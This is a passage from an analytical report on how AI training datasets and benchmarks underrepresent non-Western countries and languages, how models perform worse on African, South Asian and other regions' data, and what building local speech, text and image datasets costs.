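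Nwatu and colleagues could not identify any country represented in 9,956 of the 13,462 records (74%), even when they accepted indirect evidence such as the use of Egyptian Arabic. An empty combination of country and task therefore means that they found no documented dataset for it in these papers, though such a dataset may well exist.

Contributors to their catalogue searched country by country through Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub, national data portals and other sources, and found explicitly documented datasets for 192 of the 197 countries. So at least 34 of the 39 countries with no links in the automated collection must have at least one dataset.

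Records without any country also bias the results. English appears in 71% of them, compared with 50% of records with an explicit country. If much of that English text is American or British, the leading countries' share of the contents is larger than 36.4%.

### Why language is a poor substitute for country

Papers report a dataset's language far more often than its country, but a long list of languages is not good evidence of worldwide coverage. AtlasNLP contains 1,239 languages, and FineWeb-2, a corpus from Common Crawl, has text in 1,868 combinations of language and script, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). However, FineWeb-2 has only a little over three trillion words in total, while its English counterpart, FineWeb, has more than 15 trillion tokens. At a typical rate of three English words to four tokens, that is over three times as much text in English as in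 all the other languages together.

Even when a language has plenty of data, that data may represent only a few of the countries where people speak it. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looked at datasets for detecting hate speech, most of which consist of Twitter posts. It used the location in each user's profile, or the coordinates attached to a post, to work out the user's country.

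Most of the people who wrote the Spanish posts were in Chile and Spain. Colombia, Venezuela and Peru had much smaller shares than their numbers of Spanish speakers would suggest. Chile's large share was largely due to one dataset whose makers had searched for Chilean expressions. The exact shares are uncertain because Tonneau and colleagues could locate only 27% of the posts in the Spanish datasets they surveyed.

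The difference matters because words change meaning between countries. The Spanish verb "fregar" can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain but not in Ecuador, so a filter trained on posts from Spain may wrongly flag posts from Ecuador. Counting datasets by language would miss this problem. Among hate-speech datasets in eight languages, the English share fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. This is real progress in language coverage, but it gives little information about how well the datasets cover Ecuador.

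Portuguese and French have similar gaps. Brazil and Portugal account for about 69% of the country links among Portuguese records in AtlasNLP, although Portuguese is also the official language of Angola and Mozambique. France, Switzerland and Canada account for about 63% among French records. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, where French is the official language, has more than ten times as many people as Switzerland but isn't in the top three. Switzerland may rank that high partly because of datasets that also include German or Italian. Language is a much better guide to country for Chinese records, where China has 89% of the links.

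Adding languages changes which places appear. Basu and colleagues repeated their analysis on Re-LAION captions in four other languages, after machine-translating the captions into English. The table shows the percentage of place-naming captions that refer to each continent.

| Continent | English | Spanish | Greek | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 18.0 | 20.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
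| South America | 1.6 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 40.9 | 47.4 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 70.4 | 92.6 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

South America's share is about 16 times as high in Spanish as in English. Europe's share in Spanish is still higher, although only about one in ten native Spanish speakers lives in Spain. Some of those European captions probably describe hotels and beaches in other countries. Africa's share stays below 4% in every column, which is unsurprising because none of the five languages is African.

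Nayeem and Rafiei found a similar pattern in captions and other image text from Wikipedia. The American share was 20.0% in English and 8.5% in a combined sample of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The ten largest economies still accounted for more than half of the located records in the combined sample, so most of the coverage had shifted to other rich or large countries.

Counting datasets by language can also hide which countries they cover. AfriSpeech-Dialog contains English conversations from Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, but a count by language would record it only as English.

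## Do systems built on these datasets work worse elsewhere?

Machine learning systems tend to do worse on things that were rare in their training data, so a program trained on pictures of American and European kitchens is likely to do worse on kitchens in Burkina Faso. If such pictures are also rare in the test set, the failure barely affects the overall score. Suppose a program recognises 90% of objects in Western photographs but only 70% in Chinese and Indian ones. China and India supplied about 3% of the pictures in ImageNet and Open Images whose origin Shankar and colleagues could identify. On a test with that mix, the program would score 89.4%. On a test where the two countries supplied 35% of the pictures, roughly their share of the world's population, it would score 83%.

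### Household objects in 54 countries

To find such failures, researchers need a test set that covers the places these datasets leave out. An influential early one came from Dollar Street, a website that shows how people live at different incomes. Anna Rosling Rönnlund of the Gapminder foundation created the site, according to *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth* (2022). Its photographers spend a day in each home, where they photograph up to 135 things, such as toothbrushes and the roof, and ask the family about its income.

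*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition programs on the site's pictures of 117 kinds of object, from 264 homes in 54 countries. Five were commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Clarifai, and the sixth was trained on a dataset by the Chinese company Tencent. Annotators in the United States judged whether any of a program's top five guesses matched the label.

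Accuracy was about 10% lower for pictures from homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those from homes with incomes above $3,500 a month. It was about 15 percentage points lower for pictures from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for pictures from the United States. All six programs, including the one trained on Tencent's data, were less accurate on pictures from poorer homes. All six also mistook soap in a Nepalese home for food. Their guesses for soap beside a British sink included "faucet", "bathroom accessory" and "soap dispenser".

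DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes for the gap. The popular image datasets contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and Southeast Asia, and their makers mostly searched for pictures in English. When the researchers searched the photo site Flickr for the same things in English and Hindi, the results looked clearly different. But the study shows only a correlation, because they didn't retrain a program on more varied pictures to see whether the gap closed.

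Some of the gap may also come from Dollar Street's labels. The site labels objects by their use, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a pot that keeps things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), which relabelled the collection, gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed". A program that correctly answers "straw mat" may still be marked wrong.

### Images, speech and text in newer systems

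Later image models have had similar problems. Basu and colleagues cite work showing that CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, also becomes less accurate as household income falls. They themselves tested Stable Diffusion v1.3, an image generator trained on pictures from LAION, whose captions they had traced to countries. Its pictures of particular countries looked realistic but showed much less variety than real photographs. Both models are several years old, so these results are a poor guide to how image models perform in 2026.

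The evidence on speech is more recent. Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the system got wrong, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words the speaker said. The rate can exceed 100% if a system adds many words.

Leading speech recognition systems often have error rates below 5% on standard English tests. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) cites earlier work in which error rates were five to ten times as high for African accents. Some systems had error rates above 100% on African languages they nominally support, which makes their transcripts nearly useless.

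*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) found that speech recognition accuracy varied widely within Africa. Average error rates were as low as 12% to 18% for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but many systems exceeded 25% on West and North African accents. NVIDIA's Parakeet ranged from 9% to 33% depending on the accent, and Microsoft's Azure service from 18% to 26%. Most systems got more than 40% of words wrong in recordings of African names, numbers and spoken financial commands.

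These figures partly reflect the kind of recording. Many standard tests use speech read from a script, and conversation is harder for systems everywhere to recognize. But *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* found that accuracy dropped more steeply between read speech and conversation in African recordings than in Western ones. The published figures come from different recordings and different sets of systems, so they can't show whether the gap is closing.

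For text, the best recent evidence comes from Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*. They gave about 80 language models multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages. Some questions needed no local knowledge, while others were about the culture of a place where people speak the language. To allow for differences in difficulty, the team used a standard model from educational testing:

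$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the difficulty of the question, which the team assumed to be the same in every language, and $\theta$ is the language model's ability in the language used. On the questions that needed no local knowledge, average ability was lower in all 13 languages than in English. The last column below converts the gap into a model's chance of correctly answering a question that it has an 80% chance of getting right in English.

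| Languages | Average gap in ability | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | 54% |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | 61% |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | 65% |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | 70% |

The languages are listed from least to most digital text, and the gap shrinks steadily down the list. The figures may be optimistic, because the team dropped any model that scored 35% or less on any of the question sets.

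Results on the cultural questions were less one-sided, with an average gap of only −0.27 in Telugu and Nepali. Zhang and colleagues subtract the general gap of −1.22 from this and get +0.95, which they interpret as an advantage of using the local language to retrieve local knowledge. The result was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. They argue that the models have often learned the local facts but have trouble with the language of the question.

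Translation could produce the same pattern. The general questions were originally in English, while Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions into English from the local language. In both cases the models did relatively well in the original language. Native speakers rejected poor translations of the cultural questions, but the models may also have seen the original questions during training.

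The gap seems narrower in stronger models. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had some of the smallest general gaps, and they answered most cultural questions better in the local language than in English. But no model did better on the general questions in another language than in English. Strong performance in a language also doesn't guarantee equal performance on questions about every country. In *AdaCultureSafe* (2026), nearly all scores on cultural knowledge were above 80%, but models still did significantly better on Western countries, especially the United States.

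### How a benchmark carries local knowledge

MMLU is a widely used English-language test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to medicine. Developers who want to test a model in other languages often just translate MMLU. To find out how much of the test depends on local knowledge, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, took 50 questions from each subject and had at least three annotators check whether each one required knowledge of a culture, region or dialect.

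By majority vote, annotators counted 28% of the questions as cultural. The share was 68% in the humanities and around 3% in science and mathematics. All the questions in the Moral Scenarios subject counted, because their instructions ask about moral standards in the United States. Of the questions that annotators linked to a single culture, 86.5% were about Western culture, 4% about South Asian culture and 1.1% about African culture. Of those linked to one region, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% about Europe.

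When such a test is translated into Hindi, it measures how well a model can discuss America in Hindi. The cultural questions also affect how models rank. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the whole sample, then separately on the cultural questions and on the rest. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of five to six models per language changed rank on the cultural questions, moving 7.3 places in total. On the other questions, three to four models moved a total of 3.7 places. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B fell three places on the cultural questions in French, German and Spanish.

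However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of culture. The non-cultural questions made up 72% of the sample, so the ranking of models on them was bound to resemble the overall ranking. More than half of the cultural questions were also from the humanities, so a model's rank could change simply because it was better at history than at chemistry. Since the cultural questions are mostly about the West, a high score on them is not evidence that a model knows many cultures.

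Benchmarks written locally avoid this problem. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collects 197,243 questions in 44 languages from 1,926 exams in 52 countries. The exams range from school tests to professional certificates and driving licences, and native speakers checked the questions taken from new sources. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored about 77% on a sample. It averaged 71% in Greek but only 54% on Greek medical licensing questions, and scored 43% on Persian professional exams.

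Differences between subjects make these scores hard to interpret, since GPT-4o also scored poorly in mathematics, which is the same everywhere. History allows a better comparison, because some exams cover regional history and others cover world history. GPT-4o did better on world history in every language that had both kinds of exam, except Telugu. This is good evidence that it lacked local knowledge, although the regional exams may have been harder.

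Scoring rules can also create a gap. When Romanou and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-4o's responses from 50 tokens to 512, its score rose by 17 points in Uzbek and 13 in Armenian, but by only three on average. The model often explained its reasoning before giving the right answer, and the shorter limit cut off the response before the answer appeared.

### Does a developer's location change a model's behaviour?

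The evidence is mixed on whether building models outside the West solves these problems. *Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026) cites one study in which Chinese and American models each reflected the values of their own country, and another in which Indian models reflected Indian values no better than Western models did. Shahid argues that location matters only when the training data is largely isolated from Western text. The two studies are not equally strong.

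*The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) compares how GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered 200 questions about individualism and hierarchy. One question was whether an engineer should pursue a career-defining project or help her struggling team. GPT-4 favoured pursuing the project, while ERNIE Bot favoured helping the team. On an individualism scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4 scored 1.21 and ERNIE Bot scored −0.89.

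This is weak evidence. The researchers asked each question only once, although the models' answers could vary, and they don't explain how they turned the answers into scores. Their methods section names ERNIE Bot and an Alibaba model as examples but doesn't specify which Chinese model they used. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024) also describes a question about hierarchy that GPT-4 and the newer Ernie 4.0 answered in much the same way. Both answers were to raise a concern with a senior leader tactfully and at a suitable moment.

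Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, found nearly the opposite. They gave six models an established survey of national values, 20 times for each combination of language and instructions. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave answers closer to American than to Chinese survey results in every setting, even when the researchers asked in Chinese and told them to answer as a Chinese person. GPT-4, whose answers had strongly resembled Americans' in the earlier study, was closer to the Chinese results when questioned in English without such instructions.

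*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) also found that American and Chinese models reflect the values of their own countries, and that the language of the question generally makes no significant difference. Some of this disagreement may come from the questionnaires. Shahid cites research in which reordering the answer options changed a model's apparent values.

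The study of Indian models is more thorough. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models for Indian users with six global ones. One of their tests used 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question, they measured how similar a model's answers were to those of each country, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

$$\text{tilt} = \frac{\text{Sim}(\text{model}, \text{India}) - \text{Sim}(\text{model}, \text{US})}{1 - \text{Sim}(\text{India}, \text{US})}$$

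A tilt of 1 means complete alignment with India, and −1 means complete alignment with the United States. No model had a statistically significant tilt toward India when asked in the usual way. Sarvam-M, the strongest Indian model, had a tilt of −0.22. When Indians were asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 30% said "very good" and 17% said "very bad". The Indian model in the researchers' example gave "very bad" a probability of 98%.

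Agarwal and colleagues also tested factual knowledge. Four of the Indian models were Western models with extra training on Indian languages, so the team could compare each one with its original. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about India and the United States, before and after the extra training.

| Indian model | Western original | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
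| Gajendra | Llama 2 | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Airavata | Llama 2 | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
| Aryabhatta | Gemma | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Sarvam-M | Mistral 3.1 | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

Only 46 questions were about India, so Sarvam-M's two-point drop amounts to about one question. The paper reports the drop as statistically significant, apparently because the team asked each question 120 times and counted each repeat as a separate observation. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the extra training didn't help than that it did harm.

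In another experiment, 115 Indians wrote short texts on subjects such as their favourite festival, most of them with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Both models' suggestions made the writing more Western or presented Indian culture as exotic.

Shahid's own comparison also suggests that where a model is built does not by itself determine how it portrays a region. Falcon3-7B, from Abu Dhabi, was more likely than GPT-4 to treat the Middle East as passive and in need of Western explanation, scoring 2.18 to GPT-4's 1.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, where higher is worse. This is limited evidence, because Falcon3-7B is a small model and another language model did the scoring.

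Local models have done better in some tests of knowledge. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 to 227 exam and quiz questions per country. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B led on the Chinese questions with 85%, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. But on the Korean questions, GPT-4o scored 88%, while HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, scored 72%. On the Thai questions, GPT-4o beat a local model by 27 points, though the local model was a version of the fairly small Llama 3 8B, and its size may explain much of the gap.

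*Camellia* (2025) tested cultural bias in Asian languages, and a newer model from Alibaba's Qwen family did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The paper suggests that better access to relevant training data is a likely reason. This fits the Japanese and Korean results better than Alibaba being based in China does, but outsiders can't check it because Alibaba doesn't publish the data.

### Local data, local makers and local tests

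A country can have local data, local makers or local tests without having the other two. Local makers built the four Indian models in the table on Western base models. *INCLUDE* has local questions, but universities in Switzerland and the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere led the project.

There is some direct evidence that changing the data changes a model. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) describes how developers removed material reflecting American views from DeepSeek-V2's training data, after which the model did worse on tests of alignment with American values. Evidence that adding local material improves local knowledge is less consistent. Zhang and colleagues examined five models, each given extra training in one language. All five did better on cultural questions in that language than in English. But after the team adjusted for general language skill, only the Greek and Polish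 models had a larger local-language advantage than general-purpose models in the same language. The Persian and Arabic models seemed mainly to have become more fluent.

Machine-written examples are a cheaper source of local material. In *The Art of Asking* (2025), adapting such examples to local cultures raised the score on *INCLUDE*'s culture questions from 52.4% to 56.8%. Making the examples harder, with no cultural adaptation, raised it to 58.1%, so the improvement may have come from better training examples in general. Agarwal and colleagues think the real shortage is local text for the first and largest round of training, but they didn't test this.

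The case for local makers is harder to assess, because none of these studies compares a local and a foreign developer using the same data. Zhang and colleagues found that Chinese, Emirati and French models had a larger advantage in their home language than other models did. The difference remained after they allowed for each model's general skill in the two languages, but it could come from the training data rather than the makers' location. The study also included only two Emirati models and three French ones.

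Local tests reveal failures that translated tests miss, though they don't improve a model by themselves. Singh and colleagues tested models on human and machine translations of the same cultural questions. In Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the machine translations, probably because much of the Yoruba in their training data was also machine-translated. A developer who used only the machine-translated test would overestimate how well these models understand the Yoruba that people write.

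## What does it take to build a comparable dataset, and what does it cost?

To build a dataset, a team has to find raw material, get permission to use it, clean it, label it and check the labels. Then it has to host the files and keep them up to date. Huge amounts of English text and Western photographs are free online. Teams that need text or photographs from languages or places that are rare online often have to pay people to produce them.

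### Text from the web

*AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) describes an attempt to collect as much text in African languages as possible without paying anyone to write it. The paper comes from Data Science for Social Impact, a laboratory at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, whose AfirkaLLM project aims to build datasets and models for 40 African languages. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but together they account for only 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl, and the archive recognises only 28 of them.

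Some of these languages have little text to find. *Digitization of Oral Data for NLP of Low Resource Languages* (2026) lists several reasons, including the lack of a standard writing system and little use in schools. In other cases the text is online, but Common Crawl's software hasn't visited it. The software finds pages by following links, so it tends to miss sites that few other sites link to.

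The Pretoria laboratory therefore organised 85 contributors in 19 countries, who supplied 700 web addresses in 34 languages for the software to start from. In late 2025 Common Crawl collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains. The number of African domains rose 38-fold, and the archive gained 343,000 pages in African languages. Setswana pages increased by 279% and Luganda pages by 160%. This is a large gain from 700 addresses, but if the 343,000 pages were among the 28.75 million, about 99% of the pages collected were in other languages, probably because many African websites publish in English or French.

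### Text hidden by the wrong label

Collected pages also need correct language labels. Common Crawl labels each page's language automatically, and people who want Hausa text select the pages labelled Hausa, so they miss any Hausa page labelled Arabic. The laboratory argues that much of Africa's apparently missing text was already in the archive under the wrong label.

For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested how well language identification works on real web text. They used existing programs to find pages that seemed to be in each language. More than 80 volunteers, most of them researchers who spoke the languages, then highlighted the text that was actually in that language. The final test set has 373,230 lines in 109 languages and dialects.

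The team scored eight programs with a measure called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of lines labeled as a language that are in that language, and $R$ is the share of lines in that language that get the label. The team multiplied the score by 100 and averaged it over languages. GlotLID, the program that covers the most languages, scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on CommonLID, counting only the languages it covers. The two tests contain different languages, so the two scores are not exactly comparable, but no program scored above 79.3 on CommonLID.

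These scores don't show how much web text is lost. Many of the mistakes that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues print are on short lines full of names. For example, GlotLID labelled a list of English football tags as Banjar, a language of Indonesia. A whole page would give the program more text to judge from. GlotLID may also have been right in one of the printed cases. It labelled a headline about religious freedom as Uyghur, which it appears to be, while a volunteer labelled it as Uzbek. On the other hand, programs chose the pages, so the test can't include languages that no existing program recognises, and some volunteers had hardly anything to label.

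Programs also label pages as African when they aren't, and this is a serious problem for rare languages. If a language accounts for a share $\pi$ of all pages and a program wrongly applies its label to a share $f$ of the other pages, then

$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) f}$$

On average, each of the 28 African languages in Common Crawl accounts for about two pages in 100,000. In Ortiz Suarez and colleagues' combined tests, GlotLID's average false positive rate for African languages was 0.02%. At that rate, a search of 100,000 pages for one of these languages would find at most the two real pages and wrongly add about 20, so only about 9% of the labels would be correct. The rate on the actual web could be quite different, because language identification programs mostly confuse related languages and most of the web is in English. But the example shows how a program with a very low false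 positive rate can still produce a corpus that is mostly in the wrong language.

The Pretoria team dealt with this by using two programs, GlotLID and AfroLID, and keeping a page only if both agreed on its language. From a shortlist of 892,000 pages in the enlarged crawl, the team kept 109,062, or about 12%. This suggests that false matches were at least as large a problem as hidden text. The method loses a real page whenever either program is wrong, and it can't confirm any language outside the 401 that both programs cover.

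### How the African harvest compares with English

Most of the team's text came from collections others had already made, including FineWeb-2 and Wikipedia. The team started with about 26.6 million documents and removed roughly 9 million that were too short and 1 million exact duplicates. This left 16.5 million documents with 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. The 109,062 new pages amount to less than 1% of the remaining documents.

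The English corpus FineWeb has more than 15 trillion tokens, about 800 times as many as this whole collection. The gap in words is probably wider, because the software that splits text into tokens usually breaks African words into more pieces than English ones. *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* (Cheney, 2025) cites a study commissioned by Canada's International Development Research Centre, which estimated that the internet has more than 2,500 times as much data in English as in all African languages combined.

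The collected text is also spread very unevenly across languages. Afrikaans and Swahili account for about half of it, and five languages for two-thirds. Another 173 languages share about 0.1% of the tokens, an average of about 108,000 each, or roughly the length of one novel. The team found fewer than 10,000 tokens each for 86 languages. Better language identification is unlikely to find enough text in these languages for a large corpus.

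Raw text of this kind needs little labelling beyond its language, so most of the remaining work is getting permissions and maintaining the dataset. The laboratory recorded the licence of every source it used, but permission can also end later. For example, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that researchers may no longer use JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts in hundreds of languages.

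### Paying people to speak

Speech recognition needs recordings, and most African languages had very few. *Voice of a Continent* (2025), a survey of African speech data, includes one older collection with less than six hours of Wolof and less than four of Swahili.

The African Next Voices project paid people to record more speech. Its teams in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa collected 9,000 hours in 18 languages, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). That is more than ten times the roughly 800 hours that Longpre and colleagues' audit attributed to African makers. The news site iAfrica reports that the Gates Foundation funded the project with a $2.2 million grant, and Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* gives the same figure. Dividing the grant by the hours gives about $244 per recorded hour.

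The true cost is probably higher. Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025), three of the project's leaders, mention additional funding from Meta. Cheney reports that the Gates Foundation made separate grants in 2024 to the University of Pretoria, Data Science Nigeria and Maseno University in Kenya, and it is unclear whether the $2.2 million covers all of them. The figure also leaves out any work that universities funded themselves and the cost of maintaining the files after the grant ends.

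*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kenyan part in detail. *The African Next Voices Workshop* (Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, 2023) describes it as a one-year pilot that divided five languages among several universities and a research organisation. Its leaders still described it as current work two years later.

The team first prepared 4,727 written questions and 5,469 pictures, many of them about farming and food, to get people to talk freely. For other recordings, people read sentences aloud. The team took some of these sentences from existing texts and paid people to write or translate the rest, especially in languages such as Maasai that have little digital text.

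The project also had to build an app because it found the existing recording platforms too hard to adapt. Early versions often crashed and used a lot of mobile data, and the app didn't work reliably on older, cheap phones. Before recording could start, the project needed approval from an ethics board and a national research permit. Every speaker had to consent. Many were reluctant to provide the ID and phone numbers that the project needed to pay them, so it recruited through local people the community already trusted.

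The app checked for background noise, and then reviewers listened to the recordings. They rejected 1.5% to 5% of the read sentences and 6% to 17% of the free speech, mostly because of poor sound. Native speakers transcribed the free speech word for word and marked any words from other languages, and other people checked the transcripts. The team published the dataset on Hugging Face under a licence that allows commercial use, although users have to fill in a request form. It kept part of the data hidden as a test set.

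The finished dataset has 3,005 hours of speech from 4,677 people, an average of 39 minutes each, so the project had to recruit, train and pay about three people for every two hours. The table shows estimates of the main payments, based on the rates Wanzare and colleagues published.

| Work | Rate | Maximum quantity | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | $16 per accepted hour | 3,005 hours | $48,000 |
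| Transcribing free speech | $38 per hour | 2,336 hours | $89,000 |
| Reviewing transcripts | $27 per hour | 2,336 hours | $63,000 |
| Writing or translating sentences | $0.08 each | about 401,000 sentences | $32,000 |
| Writing questions and finding pictures | $0.08 or $0.12 each | 10,196 items | $1,000 |

The total is about $233,000, or $78 per recorded hour. This assumes that the rates for transcribers and reviewers are per hour of audio, which seems likely because $38 for an hour of work would be very high pay in Kenya. If so, the total for transcription and review is probably too high. For example, only 60% of Dholuo speakers' free speech was transcribed, and the team didn't have to pay for every sentence.

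If the Kenyan part cost about as much per hour as the whole project, these payments made up less than a third of the $244. The rest must have gone on things such as travel, venues, recruiters, software and staff, so a funder who budgeted only for speakers and transcribers would run out of money early.

Recorded hours can also be a poor measure of what a project has produced. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* describes a collection of more than 11,000 hours of speech in 21 African languages, which took three years to make. Only about 1,250 of those hours have transcripts. In the Kenyan dataset, at least 80% of the hours come with text, counting the sentences people read aloud. Untranscribed speech is useful for some kinds of training, but it can't directly teach a system which words match which sounds.

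Benchmarks are much smaller, but they aren't necessarily cheap. The Gates Foundation's *Makerere University College of Computing and Information Sciences* (2024) lists a grant of $249,400 over 18 months for a test set and guidelines for speech recognition in African languages. That is slightly more than the estimated total in the table above.

The Kenyan team aimed for 500 to 750 hours per language, which would cost $122,000 to $183,000 at $244 an hour. A Gates Foundation official told Cheney that about 40 African languages would need $50 million over four years, or $1.25 million each. If all of that were spent on speech data, it would pay for about 5,100 hours per language at the same rate. Matching the 775,000 hours in Longpre and colleagues' audit would cost about $189 million. The makers of those datasets mostly avoided this cost by taking speech from YouTube.

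### Photographs made to order

Photographs are cheaper to commission. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) at Princeton, Meta and Sony bought 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of everyday object in six regions: Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. They hired more than 4,500 people through Appen, a company that recruits workers for data tasks. Each photograph cost $1.08, or about $67,000 in total, not including the researchers' time.

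Workers received the name of an object and sent in up to three new photographs of different examples. The object had to be clearly visible and fill at least a quarter of the picture. Because workers were photographing a named object, each picture arrived with its label, which Appen's staff only had to check. Some of the wording still caused problems. For example, few workers sent pictures of stoves until the team explained that any cooking surface counted.

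The price also covered the rights to the pictures. Unlike ImageNet's makers, Ramaswamy's team owns the copyright to all its pictures and has the photographers' consent to use them for machine learning. The team told workers to avoid photographing people and licence plates, and only 0.78% of the pictures contained information that could identify someone.

At $1.08 per picture, a dataset the size of ImageNet (14.2 million pictures) would cost about $15 million. But a small, well-chosen dataset can be useful. Adding GeoDE pictures to a training set taken from ImageNet improved accuracy on Dollar Street's household photographs by 9.0%. Accuracy improved by 20.9% on GeoDE pictures held out for testing, but this result is less informative because the same workers took those pictures, under the same instructions, as the GeoDE pictures used for training.

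GeoDE is a Western dataset, because its makers worked mainly at American institutions. Most of its African pictures come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, partly because Appen already had workers there. A university in Nairobi could use the same method if it had $67,000, but it would have to either depend on a company like Appen for workers or recruit its own.

### Why small datasets cost more per hour

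Some costs are much the same for a small dataset as for a large one. If $F$ is the fixed cost, $c$ the cost of each extra hour and $n$ the number of hours, then

$$\text{average cost per hour} = \frac{F}{n} + c$$

For the Kenyan project, $c$ was about $78. If the rest of the $244 per hour was fixed cost, $F$ was about $500,000. A 500-hour project, enough for one language, would then cost about $1,080 an hour, and a 10,000-hour project would cost $128 an hour. The real difference must be smaller, because travel and recruitment costs also grow with the number of speakers. But fixed costs may still make a small project expensive for its size, such as Senegal's recent collection of 210 hours in Wolof, Pulaar and Serer (allAfrica, *Plus de 210 heures de données vocales collectées en trois langues nationales*, 2026).

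Software is the easiest fixed cost to share. The Kenyan team made its recording app open source, so the next project may not have to build one from scratch. The cost of legal work is also partly fixed, since one ethics approval can cover thousands of speakers, though each speaker still has to give consent.

Trained staff are harder to share. Several of the Kenyan researchers had worked on earlier speech collections, including the 177-hour Kencorpus. A country without that experience would have to train people first. Nwatu and colleagues found that countries with more universities tend to have more datasets. The need for trained staff may partly explain this, although those countries also tend to be larger or richer.

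Computing matters less for making a dataset than for training a model on it. GlotLID, for example, can label about 3,100 sentences a second by language on a single Apple computer. AfroLID labeled only 66 a second on the same machine, but even at that rate it would process a million sentences in a little over four hours.

Labelling costs grow with every example, and they grow faster when the labels require expertise. Labelling a treebank takes people who can analyse the grammar of every sentence, whereas almost any native speaker can say whether a picture shows a stove. Paying people to write new text is also expensive at scale, even when the pay per sentence is low. At the Kenyan rate of $0.08 per sentence, and assuming 20 tokens per sentence, a million tokens would cost $4,000. That is affordable for a language with almost no text, but a corpus the size of FineWeb would cost $60 billion.

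Volunteers can reduce the cost. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues offered co-authorship of their paper to anyone who labelled at least 100 documents. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) reports that Togo has asked its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations. But co-authorship appeals mainly to researchers, and many speakers in Kenya expected cash as soon as they finished recording.

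### Can language models do the work more cheaply?

For speech data, transcription and its review account for about $50 of the $244 per hour at the Kenyan rates, so even a perfect machine transcriber would cut the cost by only about a fifth. People would still have to find speakers and record them. For some African languages, current systems make so many mistakes that correcting a transcript would take longer than writing one from scratch.

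Machines do better at labelling text, but mostly in languages that already have plenty of data. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues compared how well four OpenAI models and GlotLID identify languages, using a sample from all six of the study's test sets.

| Program | African languages (F1) | 76 widely covered languages (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5 | 66.6 | 91.8 |
| GlotLID | 90.6 | 93.5 |

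GPT-5 nearly matched GlotLID on the widely covered languages but was 24 points behind on the African ones. The Pretoria laboratory reports this gap as a result on CommonLID alone, but the figures are for the combined sample. That sample includes Bible text, which makes up most of GlotLID's training data for many rare languages, so the comparison probably favours GlotLID. The gap may also have narrowed since, because GPT-5 scored nine points higher than GPT-4o and is no longer OpenAI's best model. Even so, GlotLID is free and uses far less computing power.

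Language models are more useful for labelling when the text is in English. Basu et al. and Nwatu et al. both used them to get mostly accurate country labels from English text, but Nwatu's team first had to check records by hand and rewrite its rules. Someone who knows the material still has to do that checking, and such people are scarce for the languages where machine labelling would help most.

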